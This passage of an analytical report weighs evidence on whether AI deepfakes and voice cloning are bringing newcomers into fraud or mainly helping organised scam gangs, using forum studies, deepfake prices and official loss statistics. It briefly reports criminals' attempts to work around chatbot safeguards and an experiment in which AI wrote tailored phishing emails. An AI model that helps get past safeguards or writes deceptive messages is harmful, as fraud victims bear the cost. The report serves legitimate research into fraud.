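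OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes similar conditions in a network that used the company's models. Its members wrote job advertisements for "chatters" in Poipet, Cambodia, and kept records of workers' debts and fines. Gangs would have little reason to recruit, house and guard workers if a chatbot could already do the whole job. Gangs' need for workers could change quickly, since newer models can sustain much longer conversations than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

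Scams still need specialists for now, but a newcomer may be able to hire outside suppliers instead of building a team. The barrier would then be mostly money and contacts. The suppliers in the leak worked with call centres that took millions, and the main uncertainty in the case for "pretty much anybody" is whether such suppliers would take on an amateur.

### What platforms and banks do

Every investment scam needs to reach victims and collect their money, so advertising platforms and banks can stop one without identifying the deepfake. Meta's documents suggest that it often chose not to. It banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain they were frauds, and it charged higher prices to those it suspected with less certainty. An advertiser rated 90% likely to be a fraud could therefore continue to advertise. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers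 less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

Meta has also shown that enforcement can work. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and began accepting new Chinese agencies again, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. He also said the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

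Fines may be too small to change this. According to one document, penalties could reach $1 billion. According to another, the legally riskiest scam advertisements, including those that impersonate public figures, bring in $3.5 billion every six months. British consumers have since begun a group legal action against Meta that could be worth billions of pounds.

Taiwan's fraud law has a rule on deepfakes, but Bhatia points out that it applies to advertisements. It would cover a fake politician promoting shares on Facebook but not the ring's private phone calls. Prosecutors did not need it, because they could charge the 57 under provisions on group fraud and money laundering. China's Ministry of Public Security has proposed a broader law aimed at companies that supply the infrastructure for online crime, which could apply to sellers like 007TG whether or not their products use AI.

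Banks are the last chance to stop a payment, and the leak shows that their checks are useful but limited. Some banks could not easily see whose money they were handling. Banking Circle, a digital bank, told Stocks and colleagues that companies receiving victims' money through it were clients of its clients. The banks named in the investigation generally said they had strong controls or had met their obligations.

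One British woman had already lost a large sum when the scammers demanded £25,000 to release it. Her bank let the first £5,000 through and blocked the payments that followed. The scammers gave her other accounts to pay into, and over the next few weeks she sent another £22,000. She reported the fraud to the police, who later wrote that they would not take the case further.

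## Outside evidence on price, skill and losses

Evidence outside the AI Incident Database covers what criminals pay for a deepfake, whether beginners can make one, and whether the public is losing more money to fraud. However, much of this evidence comes from companies that sell fraud protection.

### What criminals charge for a fake

The cybersecurity company Kaspersky (2025) announced that deepfake services had become 400 times cheaper. Its researchers had found advertisements for fake videos from $50 and fake voice messages from $30 on the darknet, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. Kaspersky's *A spike in demand* (2023) had estimated that a minute of deepfake video cost between $300 and $20,000.

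The figure of 400 appears to be $20,000 divided by $50, which compares the most expensive fake of 2023 with the cheapest of 2025. Comparing the cheapest in each year gives a much smaller fall:

$300 ÷ $50 = 6

The earlier price is per minute and the later one is per video, so even that assumes a $50 video lasts a minute. A 30-second video at $50 costs $100 a minute, a third of the old minimum, and a ten-second one costs $300 a minute, the same as the old minimum.

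The products differ too. Kaspersky (2023) described offers ranging from pornographic fakes made for revenge to fake streams for cryptocurrency scams, while the 2025 advertisements promised real-time video and audio. Live fakes are harder to make than recorded ones, so these figures may understate the fall in price for comparable work, if the sellers could deliver what they promised.

| Date | Offer | Price | Unit | Collected by |
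|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Fake video | $300 to $20,000 | One minute | Kaspersky |
| September 2025 | Fake video | From $50 | One video | Kaspersky |
| September 2025 | Fake voice message | From $30 | One message | Kaspersky |
| May 2026 | Haotian AI's live face-swapping software | $1,998 | One year's use | 404 Media |

Kaspersky collected asking prices from advertisements, which don't prove that anybody paid or received a usable fake. The Haotian figure, from 404 Media, is the only one in the table that a named buyer is known to have paid, and 404 Media does not sell fraud protection.

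Criminals also charge far more than the software costs. A fake voice message sells for $30, which is 375 times what ElevenLabs charges for a minute of cloned speech. Buyers may be paying for help, like Kramer and Haotian's customers, or to avoid having an account that the police could trace.

Rapid7, another security company, describes the criminal market for AI in 2026 as volatile and full of hype, with some sellers repackaging public models at inflated prices. It still considers the demand real and believes these services lower the skill a criminal needs. The price of the cheapest advertised fakes probably did fall between 2023 and 2025, but by a factor of a few rather than several hundred.

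### What testers have managed with ordinary tools

In early 2023, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick used a photograph and about a minute of his speech to make a fake video of himself lecturing. NPR reported that it took him eight minutes and cost $11. A passable fake was therefore already quick and cheap to make three years before Atherton's roundup.

Mollick was copying himself, however, and did not measure whether anyone believed the video. Consumer Reports' researchers came closer to a scammer's position when they cloned a colleague's voice with four of six products. But they were also used to software, and they stopped once they had a clip. No one seems to have given beginners ordinary tools and a deadline, then counted how many produced a fake that deceived somebody.

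Fred Heiding, the Harvard researcher who rated voice cloning so highly in The Guardian, has measured success more directly, but with written scams rather than cloned voices. In a 2024 experiment, he and his colleagues sent phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link, to 101 volunteers in four groups. The link was clicked by 12% of those who got a generic email and 54% of those who got one that human experts had tailored to them. The rate was also 54% when an AI system researched the recipient and wrote the email by itself, and 56% when a person checked the AI's work.

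The groups averaged only about 25 people, so the difference between 54% and 56% is not meaningful. The gap between those rates and 12% is large enough to take seriously, though the generic emails differed from the others in content as well as in who wrote them. Clicking is also a much smaller commitment than making a payment.

Heiding's team had built its own software to research each person and write to them. The experiment therefore shows that skilled people can automate an expert's work, which would help an established gang at least as much as a beginner.

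In 2025, Heiding and reporters from Reuters had ordinary chatbots write phishing emails for older people, and about 11% of 108 volunteers clicked. The recipients and emails differed from those in the earlier test, so the lower rate doesn't mean that AI had become less persuasive. The result shows that someone without special software can produce a message that works on some people, which may be enough for a scammer who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost.

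Neither experiment shows how often a cloned voice would succeed. A phone call takes up the scammer's time, and the person who answers can ask questions. A comparable test would need volunteers who had agreed to join a fraud study but did not know when the call would come, and researchers would have good ethical reasons not to imitate a relative in distress.

### What people write on cybercrime forums

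If AI were bringing many newcomers into fraud, some would probably ask for help online. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) looked for signs of this in an archive of cybercrime forums kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group. The researchers selected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them in detail. One of the two also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

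Threads about voice cloning and computer speech were few, and their number stayed fairly stable over the three years. The tools improved a great deal in that time, so if they had drawn a rush of beginners, the number of threads would probably have risen. But the software missed some threads. In a check on forum boards devoted to AI, it failed to assign 44% of the threads to any topic.

Forum members were clearly interested in using deepfakes to defraud companies and consumers, but they mostly speculated or responded to news reports. Hughes and colleagues found no real discussion of anyone doing it successfully. They suspect that more professional groups commit most of this fraud and don't discuss it on open forums.

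Romance scammers had more practical experience. In early 2025, one member described selling intimate content under a false face. He said he had started with deepfakes, used his earnings to buy a computer and software, and could now answer customers in a cloned voice and occasionally appear on a live video call. If his account is true, he needed little money to start but built up his equipment and skill over time.

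Other members doubted that newcomers could make much money this way. In a discussion of AI-generated influencers, one member predicted that 4,995 of 5,000 imitators would fail, because success depended on advertising, fake followers and luck. Some romance scammers complained that potential victims now talked to chatbots instead, or had grown suspicious of anything that seemed automated. Cheap tools may therefore attract newcomers while making the business less profitable for them.

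The clearest finding about skill concerns programming, where experienced members said chatbots saved them time, but beginners often couldn't tell why the code they received didn't work. Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI had done little to lower the skill barrier for newcomers. They also found that the safeguards on mainstream chatbots caused criminals real trouble, since workarounds often failed within days.

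This result may not apply to voice cloning, because anyone can listen to a clone and decide whether it sounds right, while a beginner can't judge a program without understanding code. The forums are better evidence about what happens after someone has made something. When the researchers extended their data to July 2026, they found that AI-assisted programming had become common. Many members announced finished projects, then complained that they couldn't make money from them.

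*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found even less interest in synthetic voices on Dread, a large English-language darknet forum. The researchers searched 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026, in nine communities that discuss hacking, stolen cards, fake documents, bank fraud and money laundering. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.3%, contained any of 32 AI-related expressions.

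The search for terms about synthetic media returned 242 matches, of which 218 were for "deepfake". All the other terms, including "voice cloning" and ElevenLabs, had only 24 matches combined. The search would have missed slang and unlisted products, but probably not enough to hide widespread interest in cloned voices.

Mentions of any kind of AI became about twenty times more frequent after ChatGPT's release. AI terms were most common in the hacking community, but even there they appeared in only 1% of the content, so Sundriyal and colleagues' description of the technology as saturating the communities that share knowledge seems too strong. The bank fraud and money laundering communities had eight mentions between them. They would have had about 52 if their members had mentioned AI as often as Dread users did on average.

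The Dread data also fit the division of labour in the leaked call-centre files. About 72% of users posted about only one stage of fraud, such as stealing card details or laundering money. Only 89 of the 50,761 accounts posted about all three later stages (forging documents, attacking banks and laundering money) and at least one earlier stage. However, people may read about a stage without posting, or practise it without discussing it.

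Both studies cover discussion on public forums, mostly among people interested in hacking, card fraud or small online schemes. Investment scammers and fake kidnappers may never visit these forums. Haotian AI sells through Telegram, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other criminals may have moved there too, but would still expect guides and resold tools to reach the forums if AI had transformed this kind of crime.

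The security company Sophos reached a similar view in *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, which revisited criminal forums about a year after the company's first study in November 2023. Many members were still sceptical of AI, although attitudes had shifted slightly. Sophos would gain more from reporting a surge in AI crime, which makes its caution more believable, but its findings are now about two years old.

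### American losses

The first official American count of AI-related fraud covers 2025. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints that year, with losses of $20.877 billion. It classed 22,364 complaints as AI-related, and those people reported losing $893 million:

$893 million ÷ $20,877 million = 4.3%

By number, AI-related complaints were 2.2% of the total.

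These shares depend on somebody recognising or suspecting AI, and a victim who never realised that a video was fake would have no reason to mention AI. IC3 uses "AI Related" as a label for tracking complaints, in addition to a crime type such as investment fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the 22,364 as complaints that referenced AI, and reports the FBI's warning that the true figure could be higher.

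The count could also be too high as a measure of deepfake fraud. A complaint might mention AI because the victim used a chatbot, or because a fake trading platform claimed to invest with AI, as Quantum AI did. Some victims may have guessed that AI was involved. The FBI's 4.3% is therefore the share of losses in complaints that mention AI, and the share that involved a cloned voice or fake video could be higher or lower.

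Investment scams caused most of the AI-related losses, $632 million according to iTnews. That was about 7% of all investment losses reported to the FBI. For all other crimes combined, the AI-related share was about 2%.

This also helps explain why the average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, almost twice the overall average of $20,699. Investment scams, with or without AI, cost each complainant about $118,500 on average. The higher figure for AI may therefore reflect the type of scam more than any advantage from the technology.

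Total losses have risen every year since 2020, but the fastest growth came before cheap voice cloning was widely available.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

ElevenLabs opened its cloning tool to the public around the start of 2023. If cheap tools were the main cause of the rise in losses, the growth rate should have increased after that, but it fell. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may have inflated the earlier figures, so AI could still have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off. The dollar increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest in the table.

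The losses in AI-related complaints are too small to explain the latest increase on their own. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses from those complaints, that would be only about a fifth of the increase.

The FTC recorded a similar rise, from 2.6 million fraud reports and just over $12 billion in losses in 2024 to 3 million reports and $15.9 billion in 2025. These losses can't be added to the FBI's, because the FTC also collects reports from other government agencies and the two totals probably overlap.

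Scammers posing as a bank, business, official or other trusted party cost people $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. Voice cloning could have contributed, but this category also includes text messages, emails and fake security alerts, and the headline figures don't separate the cases that involved AI.

An FTC official named Greisman explained the latest rise in total losses differently, attributing it partly to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). Losses that large are more likely to be the work of an established group than of a beginner.

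### British losses

British banks sort fraud cases by the story the victim believed, which makes their figures more useful for judging the effect of voice cloning. Losses to people posing as bank staff, police officers or company bosses fell, though they should have grown if cloning had made impersonation much easier.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, gives losses for scams in which the victim authorised the payment.

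| Type of scam | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as a chief executive | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Posing as police or bank staff | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Investment | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| Romance | £30.9m | £31.8m | £39.2m |
| All authorised payments | £583.2m | £484.0m | £576.4m |

Losses to fraudsters posing as police officers or bank staff were 60% lower in 2025 than in 2021, and the number of cases fell by 80%. Fraudsters posing as chief executives succeeded only 197 times in 2025 and took £5.6 million in total. Arup lost roughly £20 million in one fraud in Hong Kong, so a single success on that scale would more than quadruple the British total.

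Losses might have fallen further without voice cloning, so these falls don't prove that it is useless to fraudsters. UK Finance credits public warnings and the messages customers see while making a payment. Banks also check whether the name on an account matches the one the customer entered, which can expose a fraudster however convincing the voice. Any advantage cloning gave criminals was smaller than the combined effect of everything working against them.

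How victims first came into contact with the fraudsters suggests the same. In a sample of cases that banks shared, phone calls and text messages led to 45% of losses from authorised payments in 2022 and 28% in 2025. Record-keeping could explain part of that fall, because the share of losses with no known starting point rose from 4% to 24%.

Losses to investment scams, by contrast, rose 40% in 2025 to the highest on record. UK Finance says fraudulent advertisements and social media posts are driving these scams, which matches the cases in Atherton's roundup. It has no separate figure for deepfakes. Many victims take months or years to realise that an investment was fake, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 must come from scams that began earlier.

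Total British fraud losses, including those from stolen cards and hacked accounts, were £1.28 billion in 2025, 4% more than in 2024 but slightly below the 2021 peak of £1.31 billion. Since 2022, total losses have roughly doubled in the United States but risen by only about 6% in Britain. Criminals in both countries can buy the same voice and video tools, so differences in banking, enforcement and reporting must matter a great deal.

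### Figures from companies that sell protection

Companies that sell fraud detection tend to describe much faster growth. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin wrote that AI lowers barriers for criminals. BioCatch recorded a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while UK Finance's count of authorised scams that led to a loss rose by 7%. Both figures could be right if banks stopped more attempts, but BioCatch may also have become better at detecting them.

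Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast from Shufti, which sells identity checks. The headline suggests an explosion of fake faces, but Shufti's own breakdown points elsewhere. AI-generated documents made up 11.9% of the deepfake fraud it tracked in 2025, and it expected them to increase by 3,892%:

11.9% × 38.92 = 463 percentage points

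Fake documents account for almost all of the 495% increase Shufti forecast. Invented identities would add about 31 percentage points. Live video deepfakes and face swaps, the categories most like the video calls in the incident records, would together add about one. The forecast covers attempts to fool a company's identity check rather than attempts to persuade a person to send money.

### Do scams that buy AI tools earn more?

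Chainalysis, the company that traced payments to Haotian AI, estimated in January 2026 that scam operations whose blockchain records show payments to AI suppliers took in $3.2 million each on average. Operations without such payments took in $719,000. The first group took in about 4.5 times as much, but that difference alone doesn't show that AI made the scams more profitable.

The same gap could appear if the tools had no effect and larger gangs were more likely to buy them. In the invented example below, large gangs earn $5 million each and small ones earn $500,000 each, whether or not they use AI.

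| | Large operations | Small operations | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy AI tools | 60 | 40 | $3.2 million |
| Don't buy them | 44 | 856 | $0.72 million |

For the buyers, the calculation is:

(60 × $5m + 40 × $0.5m) ÷ 100 = $3.2m

More than half of the large operations buy AI tools, compared with about one in 22 of the small ones. This difference alone reproduces Chainalysis's result almost exactly. The pattern is also realistic, because a gang with many workers has more use for a $2,000 face-swapping package and more money to buy it.

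The comparison would also count scammers who use free software or pay for a subscription by card as not using AI, because they leave no cryptocurrency payment to an AI supplier. Small operators seem especially likely to use these options. A better test would follow the same operations before and after they bought a tool, alongside similar ones that didn't buy it.

### New offenders or more productive gangs

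Mylius's remark implies that AI mainly brings new people into fraud, while in Atherton's account it mainly helps established groups. The evidence should look different in each case.

| | If AI mainly brings in new offenders | If AI mainly helps existing groups | What the data show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | Beginners report success | Experienced users gain most | Experienced users gain most, chiefly in programming |
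| Growing scams | Simple impersonation, which one person can run | Investment and romance scams, which need sustained work | In Britain, impersonation fell while investment and romance scams rose |
| Loss per victim | Flat or falling, as amateurs take small sums | Rising, as skilled groups take more | In FBI complaints, up from about $5,300 in 2020 to $20,699 in 2025 |
| Buyers of AI services | Mostly small operations | Mostly large operations | Operations that pay AI suppliers earn more on average |

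The data fit the second column better in every row, although none of the rows is decisive. Loss per victim, for example, began rising before the present tools, so the rise shows that organised fraud has grown but not that AI caused the growth. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. Those scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, about a third of all losses in the FBI report.

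A defender of Mylius could fairly object that amateurs barely affect loss figures. If AI had drawn 10,000 new people into fraud in the United States and each stole $5,000 in a year, they would take $50 million in total, or 0.24% of the losses reported to the FBI. Many victims of such small thefts would never file a complaint. An increase in offenders on that scale could therefore matter to the police without being visible in any national total.

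The evidence is stronger on where the money goes than on how many people commit fraud. Police and courts could help answer the second question by recording how many people charged with deepfake fraud had no earlier offences and no links to an organised group. No agency appears to publish that number.
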